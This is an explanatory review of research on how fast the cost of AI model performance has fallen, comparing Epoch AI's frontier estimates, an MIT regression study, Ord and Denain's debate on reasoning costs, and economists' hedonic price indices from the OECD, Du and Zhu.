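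Ihle used the middle value, about two months, as his main estimate for WeirdML. But Gundlach and colleagues' regression treats the date as exact, so the figures to compare with theirs are 33x and 31x. Those rates are still fast even though they count every token, so moving from token prices to task costs doesn't by itself produce a slow rate.

The data also have weaknesses. Ihle ran the models in the summer of 2025 and assigned those costs to their release dates. That is fine for proprietary models, whose prices rarely change, but hosts may have charged more for open-weight models when they first came out. The results also depend on the order of releases. If OpenAI had released its expensive o1-preview a day before o1-mini, instead of on the same day, the line for 35% accuracy would have started with a huge one-day fall. The eleven lines also share the same models, so they provide much less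 information than eleven independent lines would.

### Archived prices multiplied by tokens used

The broadest of these studies came from MIT in November 2025, with a revision in March 2026. Gundlach and colleagues collected prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from Internet Archive copies of the Artificial Analysis website. For each model and date, they took the lowest input and output prices from any seller. They multiplied these by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs, dividing the tokens by the number of runs if Epoch AI had run a benchmark several times.

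The researchers treated each price change as a new data point. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 price points for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, had only 21 price points for 19 models. The third benchmark was OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME contest. They dropped prices of zero, which they took to be promotions, and price increases, which usually meant that a cheap host had stopped offering an old model.

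Their regression has the form

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × (time in years) + error

where logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, which reflects how hard the last few points are to gain. β₁ captures how much more a better score costs at a given date. β₂ captures how the cost changes over time at the same score, and e^(−β₂) is the factor per year. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ was about −1.67, or 5.3x a year.

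Epoch AI had fitted a separate line for each threshold, whereas this model uses a single rate for all scores on a benchmark. That makes much better use of sparse data, but it averages over score levels whose own rates differ widely.

The main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier. The brackets give 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Frontier models | All models | Open-weight frontier models |
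|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8x (2.1 to 6.8) | 4.6x (2.2 to 9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0x (3.7 to 13.2) | 4.7x (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6x (0.4 to 6.9) | too little data |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the frontier results as a fall of 5x to 10x a year. There is good evidence that costs fell for GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, but the intervals are too wide to show that the two benchmarks differ. The SWE-bench Verified result is close to uninformative because its interval runs from a 32-fold fall to an increase of nearly half (a factor below 1 means that costs rose).

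The rate of cost decline among all models was slower than the frontier rate by "almost a factor of 2", according to the paper's summary. The gap was a factor of 1.4 on GPQA Diamond and 2.9 on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers attribute it to developers designing some models for speed or other skills rather than for low cost on these tests. The frontier rate suits a customer who always picks the best deal for one task, while the slower rate is closer to what a typical new model offers.

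Open-weight models offer a partial check on whether competition is behind the fall, because rival hosts should keep profit margins thin. Costs on the open-weight frontier fell at about 4.6x a year on both benchmarks, which is most of the GPQA Diamond result but less than half of the mock AIME result. After also removing hardware gains, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about 3x a year to better algorithms. Among all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, however, the rate was only 1.2x, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, which is compatible with no fall.

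### Why these rates are lower than Epoch AI's

Epoch AI's median rate was 50x a year, about five to ten times higher than the rate Gundlach and colleagues found. The Gundlach team says its rate was lower because it counted tokens, studied a later period and used almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Counting tokens must matter for reasoning models, which the earlier study excluded. It probably explains little for other models, since the largest gap in Epoch AI's own check was a factor of two.

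The MIT data's later start has a large effect at some scores. At GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the lowest price in Epoch AI's data fell from $37.50 to $0.50 by March 2024. The MIT data begin in April 2024, so they miss that 75-fold fall. But a later start doesn't always lead to a lower estimate, since Epoch AI's median rate of decline went up when it excluded data from before 2024.

A larger sample limits how much any single model can affect the estimated rate, though it doesn't inherently tend to lower it. Epoch AI's 900x line was steep mostly because of Phi 4. One test result can't change the slope of a regression with 53 observations that much.

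Gundlach and colleagues didn't measure how much each difference contributed. They could have done so by running their regression on Epoch AI's dates and models, changing one thing at a time. Their frontier also differs from Epoch AI's because it includes better models that cost more, not just those that set a new low price.

### Why the best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of the highest-scoring model is rising 3x to 18x a year. This estimate is much less certain than it looks, because only seven models set a record on GPQA Diamond and only five did on each of the other two benchmarks.

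The cost of getting the top score on a benchmark can rise while the cost of every fixed score falls. Suppose last year's best model cost $100 to run on a benchmark. If the cost of a fixed score falls 5x a year, matching that model's score now costs $20. If the cost of the top score triples over the same year, running this year's best model costs $300, which is 15 times the current cost of matching last year's score.

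*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) shows how much more a higher pass rate can cost. It has 77 long tasks for AI agents, systems that use a computer to work through a job in many steps. Running the full set costs about $285 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest pass rate. That is $19 per solved task for hy4 and $838 for Astra. These figures imply that hy4 solved about 15 tasks and Astra about 36, so each extra solved task cost around $1,400.

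Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate real progress from higher spending. Record scores rose 48% faster than frontier models' cost-adjusted scores on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on the mock AIME. Higher spending was therefore associated with about a third of the progress in record scores on GPQA Diamond and a little over a tenth on the other two. These shares are rough because each comes from comparing trends in two different samples.

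### Are the costs of reasoning here to stay?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in a series of essays in late 2025 that AI companies were increasingly achieving progress through computation that customers must pay for at every use. One of the essays, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed it was developed from.

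Reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, could have made the model better at using the same number of tokens or taught it to make good use of many more. Ord used the reasoning model's results at different token counts to estimate what it would score with as many tokens as the older model used. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to better use of tokens, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

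| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, so it cost up to 30 times as much. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but the extra tokens cost money every time someone uses the model.

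In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord then argued that this would continue. In a chart OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more computation at the time of use raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases while this kind of training was a tiny part of their budget, but Ord thought it would not stay that small for much longer. In the abstract of his preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he concludes that most further gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

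Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026. He agreed that longer reasoning drives many of the gains and can be expensive at first, but doubted it would stay that way. Developers can train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, models can learn to reason more briefly, and hardware and software keep getting cheaper to run. His main example was the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, which fell about 3x in eight months, or roughly 5x a year, as token use dropped from 43 million to 5 million. Denain put the general trend "very roughly" at 5x to 10x a year. At 10x, a job that an AI system could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 after a year and $500 after two.

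He also questioned the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better training methods can make reinforcement learning more productive. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one.

Ord makes a good case that the first reasoning models got most of their gains from using extra tokens, although his breakdown covers only one pair of models. His forecast is much weaker, since it extends a few trends from OpenAI's charts. Denain shows that an expensive level of performance can become much cheaper within months, and the MIT results independently support his figure of 5x to 10x. But Denain's own evidence is thin, consisting mainly of one comparison on one benchmark, and he warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real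 work. He also expected the decline to slow eventually, because a model can only get so small before it loses general ability.

Denain and Ord are largely talking about different customers. Denain's point applies to someone with a fixed task who can wait for the price to fall. Ord is right about anyone who always needs the newest capability, because there is always a new and expensive level above the one that just became cheap. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* suggests that the wait can be short, since by August 2026 cheap models matched the flagship models of one quarter earlier on most of its agent and professional benchmarks.

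### Compared with the cost of a person

Denain also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who argues that even the initial cost matters only relative to what a person would charge for the same task. A $1,000 AI run saves money if it replaces a week of an engineer's work, but not if it replaces ten minutes.

Ord had made such a comparison in December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a chart from METR, which measures AI agents by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate for the agent's work.

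A human software engineer cost $120 an hour in this data. At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more on tasks near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Ord cautioned that METR had only estimated the costs of the OpenAI models, and that the true figures might be several times lower.

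At $350 an hour, o3 costs 2.9 times as much as the engineer. If costs fall 5x a year, o3 will match the engineer's cost in about eight months, and at 10x in less than six. But at its time horizon o3 fails half the time. Dividing by the success rate, as cost-of-pass does, gives $700 per successful hour. Matching the engineer would then take about 13 months at 5x and nine at 10x, assuming that spotting the failures costs nothing.

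Ord predicted that practical use would lag further and further behind what the best agents can do, and this could happen even if prices fall fast. If the cost of record performance triples each year relative to a person's, while the cost of any fixed level of performance falls to a fifth, the lag grows by about eight months every year. Threefold is the low end of the increases Gundlach and colleagues found, though they measured short benchmark questions and bug fixes rather than METR's longer tasks.

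## Epoch's estimate of September 2026: thirteen times a year

Epoch AI's 2025 study compared prices per token and left out reasoning models. Epoch's September 2026 estimate includes them and counts every token. Luke Emberson and David Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a fixed score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. That is much slower than the 50x median of the earlier study, but somewhat faster than the 5x to 10x that Gundlach and colleagues found with prices up to November 2025.

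### The five benchmarks

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on a Portuguese technology site, lists the five benchmarks in the study:

- GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions
- OTIS Mock AIME, the practice problems for a school mathematics contest
- FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3, which leave out its hardest problems
- Chess Puzzles, a set of 100 chess positions
- Mystery Game Puzzles, based on a game that Epoch AI has not published

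Epoch AI runs all five tests itself. It also runs SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, according to its *Included benchmarks*, but the study doesn't use that test. The 13x figure therefore covers mathematics, science and games, and may not hold for programming or long jobs done by agents.

The chess positions are new. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) explains that a program played the first six moves of each game at random, then let the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then looked for positions where the weaker player had missed the single best move. The program removed easy ones, such as those where the best move captures an undefended piece. Five experienced human players each tried a sample of 20 puzzles, and the top two solved 75%. When Epoch AI released the test in December 2025, no frontier model had reached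 40%.

The test has only 100 puzzles, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a cheap model can reach or miss a threshold by luck. Phi 4 had the same effect on the 900x line in Epoch AI's earlier study.

For GPQA Diamond, Emberson and Roodman adjust the scores for guessing, so that a model which picks answers at random scores zero:

adjusted score = (share correct − 25%) / 75%

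A score of "75%" in the study therefore means the model answered 81.25% of the questions correctly. On the same scale, GPT-4's 33% would be about 11%, so this threshold is far harder to reach than the one in Epoch AI's lead example of 2025.

### Many scores from a single run

The study follows the cheapest-model frontier, which describes a customer who keeps switching to the cheapest option for each task.

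Reasoning models make the frontier harder to draw, because the same model can reach many scores depending on how long it reasons. A model that scores 90% in a full run may also be the cheapest way to score 60% if stopped early, but the full run shows only the cost of scoring 90%.

Emberson and Roodman filled in the lower scores by simulating smaller token budgets from the transcripts of full runs. They credit the procedure to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. For example, a model might answer every question correctly, using 2,000 tokens on each question in one half and 10,000 on each in the other. Its full run scores 100% and uses an average of 6,000 tokens per question. With a limit of 2,000 tokens per question, the model would still have answered the first half but run out of tokens on the rest, so it would score 50% at 2,000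 tokens per question. Repeating this for other limits gives a curve of scores and costs without the expense of another run. The frontier at any date is the lowest cost for each score across the curves of all the models available by then.

Simulating a token limit probably overstates the cost of low scores, because a model told that its budget is small may reason more briefly, or at least guess before the tokens run out. This error would mostly affect models that reason at length, which are the newer ones, so it would make the measured decline in cost too slow.

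### The average and the spread around it

The rates differ by type of task. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, reports them in groups.

| Benchmarks | Fall per quarter | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games (chess and the mystery game) | 39% to 43% | 7x to 10x | 3.6 to 4.3 months |
| Mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath) | 50% to 52% | 16x to 19x | 2.8 to 3.0 months |
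| Average of all five | 47% | 13x | 3.2 months |

The summary gives no separate rate for GPQA Diamond. If 13x is a plain average of the five log rates, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score must have fallen by roughly 16x to 18x a year. The researchers caution that the figures are inexact because they have only three years of data and there are several reasonable ways to take the average. They also found that the cost of a given score falls more slowly over time, so the average depends on the mix of new and old scores in the data.

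If the five benchmarks were a random sample of all the tests Epoch AI could have used, the 95% range for the average would be roughly 8x to 22x a year. The true uncertainty could be larger, because the tests were not picked at random and many of the same models appear on all of them.

The rates also depend on when the data end. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes the published charts, in which the cost of a fixed score fell fairly steadily on OTIS Mock AIME and in bursts on GPQA Diamond. On FrontierMath, the cost hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A study with data ending at the start of 2026 would have found a much lower rate for FrontierMath.

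The end date may also explain part of the gap between this study and Gundlach and colleagues', whose prices stop in November 2025. The studies' different ways of drawing the frontier may contribute too. On OTIS Mock AIME, Gundlach and colleagues' interval easily covers Epoch AI's 16x to 19x for mathematics, so the two studies are compatible. On GPQA Diamond, even the top of their interval, 11.5x, is below the 16x to 18x implied by Epoch AI's average.

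### The 725-fold example

The study's main example is much more dramatic than its average. On January 31, 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI model. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004. Roodman and Bye give the fall as 725-fold. (The rounded prices give 750.)

A 725-fold fall over 18 months is a rate of about 81x a year, since 725^(12/18) ≈ 81. At the average rate of 13x a year, the cost would have fallen 47-fold in that time, to about 0.6 cents a question. Roodman and Bye illustrate both rates with a $50,000 car. At the average rate, it would cost $296 after two years, while at the GPQA Diamond rate it would cost $69 after a year and a half.

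Part of the fall comes from OpenAI's decision to cut Luna's list price by 80% in July 2026, which made the same answer five times cheaper without any change in the model. If the $0.0004 includes the cut, the remaining fall is 725 / 5 = 145-fold, or about 28x a year. In log terms, the cut accounts for about a quarter of the total (ln 5 / ln 725 = 0.24).

The rest must come from a lower price at launch and from shorter answers. Even at 20 cents per million tokens, $0.0004 pays for only 2,000 tokens, including the question, and at $1 per million it pays for 400. Luna therefore needed little written reasoning to answer 81% of the questions correctly, whereas the 2025 model needed 30 cents' worth.

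It isn't certain which model that was. Roodman and Bye, Pplware and Tom's Hardware all call it o3, but the model OpenAI released on January 31, 2025 was o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper one, and o3 did not go on sale until April. The cost fits o3-mini less well than the date does, because Erol and colleagues paid only about 2 cents for each of its attempts at an AIME problem. A higher reasoning setting could account for some of the difference. If the model was o3, the same fall took about two and a half months less, and the annual rate is about twice as high.

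| | Fall began in January 2025 (o3-mini) | Fall began in April 2025 (o3) |
|---|---|---|
| Including Luna's price cut | 81x a year | about 160x a year |
| Without the price cut | 28x a year | about 47x a year |

All four rates are well above 13x, so the example is unusual whichever model it starts with. Like the 900x line in Epoch AI's 2025 study, it is a real price drop on one test, but it does not represent the general pace.

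Luna's price cut saves customers money, so a study of prices should count it. But it is weak evidence of technical progress, and OpenAI could reverse it. The cut was also unusual, because AI companies had rarely repriced their proprietary models. In the summer of 2026 they began competing harder on price. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks.

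The cut may also affect the average, because it comes at the end of the data. At 13x a year, the cost of reaching a given score falls about 2,200-fold in three years. If the last price for that score is Luna's, leaving out the fivefold cut would reduce the total fall to about 440-fold, or 7.6x a year. This is close to the largest effect the cut could have, because Luna is not the cheapest model for every score and an average over many scores and dates depends less on the last price.

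### Three years of data for a five-year claim

Roodman and Bye write that the price of thought has fallen 13x a year "over the past five years", but Epoch AI's measurements on the five benchmarks begin in 2023. Roodman and Bye cite "coarser evidence" for the earlier period, which starts in November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. Tom's Hardware describes the early part of the series as an extrapolation from the later trend and outside research.

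At 13x a year, the cost falls about 370,000-fold over five years. The three measured years account for about 2,200-fold of that, and the two unmeasured years before them account for the remaining factor of 169.

The available early prices support the extrapolation. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 and scored much higher on MMLU. That is a 30-fold fall in 16 months, or about 13x a year. Price per token is a fair measure for such early models. But the comparison involves only two models from one company, and OpenAI's cut to GPT-3's own price in September 2022, to $20, accounts for a third of the fall in log terms. These early prices are therefore consistent with 13x a year, but they are much weaker evidence for it than the later measurements.

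### Compared with earlier technologies

Roodman and Bye claim that AI seems to be getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. They compare it with four others, using long price series. Pplware gives the dates and annual rates.

| Technology | Period | Factor per year | Halving time | How many times faster AI's price falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential electricity in the US | 1892 to 1973 | 1.05x | 14 years | 54 |
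| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991 to 2024 | 1.16x | 4.7 years | 18 |
| Computing | 1940 to 2001 | 1.51x | 20 months | 6 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001 to 2025 | 1.84x | 14 months | 4 |

The last column shows how many years each technology took to get as much cheaper as AI does in one, calculated as a ratio of log rates. For DNA sequencing, it is ln 13 / ln 1.84, or about 4.2 years. For electricity, it is more than half a century.

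The series cover different periods. The computing series stops in 2001, and the electricity series stops in 1973, so it misses the recent growth of cheap solar power, as Tom's Hardware points out. The AI series covers only the first five years in which companies sold language models, while the others cover 24 to 81 years and average over fast and slow stretches. Sequencing, for example, got cheaper much faster than its average in the years after 2007, when new machines replaced the old method. It would be fairer to compare AI with each technology over the five years when its cost fell fastest, and AI's lead over sequencing would probably shrink.

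The goods differ too. A kilowatt-hour supplied the same amount of energy in 1973 as in 1892. The researchers acknowledge that the price of thought combines varied, changing services, while the other series use market prices for products that are probably more uniform. The AI series also assumes that customers always buy from the cheapest seller.

Even so, AI's lead over the long-run averages doesn't depend on the exact figure. At 7x a year, the slowest rate among the five benchmarks, AI's price would still fall about three times as fast as that of DNA sequencing. But the price of computing has fallen far more in total, roughly 100 billion-fold over six decades.

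### Do developers train their models for the tests?

Like the 2025 estimates, the 13x figure may be too high because developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, a practice often called "benchmaxxing". This would raise the estimate only if developers tune newer, cheaper models more heavily than they tuned the older ones. Otherwise tuning inflates old and new scores alike and leaves the measured rate unchanged.

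Mystery Game Puzzles offers a way to check. Developers can't train a model for a game they don't know, so the scores should be free of this kind of tuning. The chess positions are partly protected, because they appear in no other source and models released before December 2025 predate the test. But a developer can still train a model to play better chess in general.

On the two game tests, the cost of a fixed score fell by 7x to 10x a year, compared with 16x to 19x in mathematics. Tom's Hardware describes the protected tests as having randomised elements, and takes the faster decline on the others as a sign that some tuning has affected the data. If tuning explained the whole difference, the games would give the true rate and the 13x average would be too high. Most of the measured decline would remain even then, because the game rates are at least three-quarters of the average on a log scale.

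Tuning may also explain less of the difference than this. Developers have worked hard on training reasoning models to solve mathematics problems, which are good training material because a program can check the answers automatically. This training really does make models better at mathematics. Developers have less reason to work on chess puzzles, because few customers need a model to solve them. The decline could therefore be slower for games even if no one had tuned a model to a particular test. Two game tests are too few to tell these explanations apart.

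Emberson and Roodman accept that tuning is a risk and that a good benchmark score isn't the same as useful work. They still consider it beyond dispute that prices have fallen very fast. The Hindustan Times column *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also argues that tuning alone cannot explain the result. The game tests support that view for puzzles with a checkable answer. They can't show whether the cost of ordinary office work, which has no answer key, has fallen as fast.

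### What customers and sellers actually pay

Few customers will save as much as the frontier suggests, because they don't move to the cheapest model every time a new one comes out. Switching takes money and effort. A company has to check that the new model works for its own tasks and trust that its price will last. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, a reader called Mira pointed out that finishing a real job also involves retries, software to check the results and a person to approve them. Mira expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly than 13x a year.

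Another reader, Nils H. Lehr, asked about AI companies' losses. Investors have let these companies sell below cost, so prices may have fallen partly because the companies subsidise their customers. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter if the study added those losses to the price.

Subsidies speed up the decline in prices only if they keep growing as a share of cost. Suppose sellers broke even in 2023 and their costs then fell 10x a year while prices fell 13x. After three years, prices would cover 46% of costs, which is conceivable for companies with rich investors. If costs had fallen by only 5x a year, prices would cover just 6%, which would be much harder to sustain. Growing subsidies could therefore account for a modest part of the 13x, but probably not most of it.

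## Price indices that find a slower fall, 2025 to November 2026

Economists have also measured the price of AI the way they measure the price of computers or software, and they find a much slower fall than Epoch AI's 13x a year. Their indices cover the whole market instead of only the cheapest model at each score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the most detailed of these studies, estimates that the quality-adjusted price of a token fell about 1.7x a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

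### How a price index treats a new model

The cheapest-model frontier tracks the price paid by a customer who always takes the best deal, while a price index averages over everything on sale, including old models that few people have a reason to buy. Statistical agencies use such indices to separate changes in quantity from changes in price. For example, if spending on AI doubles while the index halves, customers are getting four times as much AI.

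Suppose a market has two models in January and a third by July.

| Model | Score | January price | July price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 60 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 60 | not on sale | $1 |

A matched-model index compares each model's price with the same model's earlier price. The prices of A and B didn't change, so the index shows no change. The cheapest-model frontier at a score of 60 falls 75%, from $4 to $1.

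A hedonic index gives a figure in between. It fits one equation to all five prices:

ln(price) = α + β × score + δ(month)

Here β is the amount that one extra point of score adds to the log price. The change in δ from January to July is the change in log price at the same score. Least squares gives a β of about 0.05 and a fall in δ of 0.40, which means the price fell by 33%.

Of that 0.40, 0.23 comes from a fall in the average log price of the models on sale, because the new model is cheap. The other 0.17 comes from a rise in their average score from 50 to 53.3, as each extra point adds 0.05.

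Model B slows the fall in the index. Anyone who knows about C has no reason to buy B, but the index gives them equal weight. If B's seller withdrew it, the hedonic index would show a fall of 50%, although the lowest price for reaching each score would not change. Real price lists have many models like B, including the original GPT-4.

According to Zhu, agencies use the matched-model method for software by default, even though it misses the gains from new models.

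### The OECD's index

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes one of the first quality-adjusted price indices for AI. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that the index had fallen by 80% on average in two years. Zhu dates the fall to the 22 months from March 2023 to January 2025, which gives an annual log rate of 0.88, or a 2.4x fall each year.

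The OECD has since updated the index. Its 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports a fall of nearly 80% for language models between January 2024 and April 2026, a rate of about 2x a year.

The OECD's method tends to give a slower fall than the cheapest-model frontier. The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on the underlying database, defines a model's price as its average across all the companies that offer it. Epoch AI used the median across hosts for open-weight models, and Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price.

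The OECD also tries to account for the hidden tokens of reasoning models:

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

The coefficient is 1 for ordinary models. For reasoning models, the note defines it as visible output tokens divided by all output tokens, a ratio below 1 that would make these models look cheaper. Take a model that charges $1 for input and $4 for output and writes four hidden tokens for every visible one. The formula gives $0.95 as written and $5.75 with the ratio inverted, compared with $1.75 for an ordinary model at the same prices. The OECD presumably meant the inverted ratio. If it applied the formula as written, the index overstates how far prices have fallen since reasoning models became common.

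Even a correctly adjusted index would not measure the cost per task. The OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the effective cost of using AI may rise while the index falls.

André and colleagues also tracked what they call the AI economic frontier, the models with the best trade-off between price and performance each month. Cheaper and better models replaced about 30% of the models on it every month, so a customer who wanted to stay on the frontier would have had to switch often.

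### Price tiers

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices by hand for models from 2020 to 2026, sorted them into three tiers by input price, and fitted an exponential decline to each tier.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Halving time | Factor per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9x | 0.19 |
| Mid-tier | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6x | 0.31 |
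| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2x | 0.03 |

The last column shows how much of the variation in prices the curve accounts for. It is low for the two cheaper tiers and close to zero for flagships. Du attributes the flagship result to reasoning models, which often launched at very high prices. They cost 83 times as much as other models in the third quarter of 2024, but about half as much by early 2025, because DeepSeek-R1 had come out at $0.55 per million input tokens.

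These rates are a poor measure of how fast the price of a fixed capability fell, because Du defined the tiers by price. When a 20-cent model matches an old $30 flagship, it enters the data as another economy model, and the flagship tier shows no fall. The largest savings come from moving down a tier, and the fits leave those out. In Du's figures for the whole market, the price fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, in February 2025. That is 3.9x a year, about twice as fast as in any of the tiers.

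The tiers also overlap. Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship but also starts a typical mid-tier path with it, from GPT-4 at $30 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025.

Du also found that the trend changed in May 2024, when GPT-4o and a very cheap DeepSeek model came out. This fits Epoch AI's suggestion that prices fell faster in 2024. But Du tried many dates and chose the one with the strongest result, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence. Only 16 of the prices come from before the change.

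### How Zhu measured capability

Zhu's index uses far more data. It starts with 21,024 list prices from February 2024 to August 2026, covering 3,208 models and 86 providers. Most come from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website, which Gundlach and colleagues also used. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand and found no errors, though all 40 were from the most recent month.

A hedonic index needs one measure of quality for every model, and no single benchmark covers them all. Zhu therefore combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into a capability scale for 782 models. The equation is

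logit(score of model m on benchmark k) = a_k × (θ_m − d_k) + error

where θ_m is the model's capability, d_k is the benchmark's difficulty and a_k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logit is the same transformation that Gundlach and colleagues used. Zhu set a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond, which fixes the units. A model with a θ of 0 should score 50% on that benchmark, one with a θ of 1 should score 73%, and one with a θ of 2 should score 88%.

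Few benchmarks have scores for both old and new models. Zhu chose ten that do as anchors, fitted the equation to them first, and then placed the other 54 on the same scale. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, and it still had to distinguish between recent models.

Of the 782 models, 500 also had prices. Zhu fitted the hedonic equation to these, with θ in place of the score, in overlapping 13-month windows. Zhu kept only the price change between the last two months of each window and chained these changes together. The windows let β change over time, and it fell. One extra standard deviation of capability multiplied a model's price by about 3.5 in the first window but only 1.9 in the last. The first window ends in January 2025, so the index starts then, although the prices go back to February 2024.

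### A fall of 40% a year

Zhu posted the paper in late August 2026 and revised it in November. In the revised version, the index falls about 40% a year (1.7x) from January 2025 to July 2026. This is a log rate of 0.51 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89 (1.1x to 2.4x). The matched-model index falls about 7% a year over the same months, a log rate of 0.07.

All of the decline in Zhu's index comes from better models. The average list price of the models on sale did not fall over those 18 months. Customers got more capable models for about the same money, a gain that a matched-model index does not measure.

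The estimated fall depends on how Zhu handles errors in the capability estimates. In the main method, Zhu draws 20 plausible capability values for each model, runs the regression on each set and combines the results. Random noise in a measure of quality weakens its apparent link with price, so this method gives less weight to improvements in capability. Using the best single estimate for each model raises the rate to 0.89. A third method, which corrects the estimates for their expected error, gives roughly 0.75.

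| | All ten anchors | Without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 plausible values per model (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Best single estimate per model | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The range from 0.34 to 0.89 corresponds to a fall of 1.4x to 2.4x per year. Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data.

Some of Zhu's other specifications give still lower rates. A single regression over all months from February 2024 to July 2026 gives 0.26, and 7-month windows starting in July 2024 give 0.31. Both intervals include zero. Of the 15 specifications Zhu registered in advance, 13 show a faster fall than the matched-model index. The other two use 25-month windows and cover only the first half of 2026.

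The fall was also very uneven. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of it, and starting one month later lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. The index had dropped by about 56% by the end of 2025, then rose by around 5% from January to July 2026, though the interval for that change allows for a modest fall or a larger rise. Zhu warns against using the rate as a forecast.

### Six suspect benchmarks

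The last column of the table gives Zhu's results without six anchors that look unreliable, possibly because developers trained models on their questions. The cleanest check for such training compares models released before an anchor was published with models released after it. This check is impossible for seven of the ten anchors, including MMLU, because nearly every model in the data is newer than they are.

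Zhu instead grouped models by release year and looked for benchmarks on which models from some years did better than their capability predicts. Six of the nine anchors that allowed this test showed this pattern. Leaked questions could explain it, but so could the many other differences between models from different years.

Dropping the six hardly changes how the models rank, and the rankings with and without them have a correlation of 0.998. But it lowers the log rate from 0.89 to 0.38 with the best single estimates.

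This can happen because a hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are, while a ranking shows only their order. On both versions of the scale, the average model on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in 18 months. With all ten anchors, a model one standard deviation better typically cost 2.7 times as much, so the improvement corresponded to a 4.4-fold difference in price. Without the six anchors, a model one standard deviation better cost only 1.6 times as much, and the same improvement corresponded to a 2.1-fold difference.

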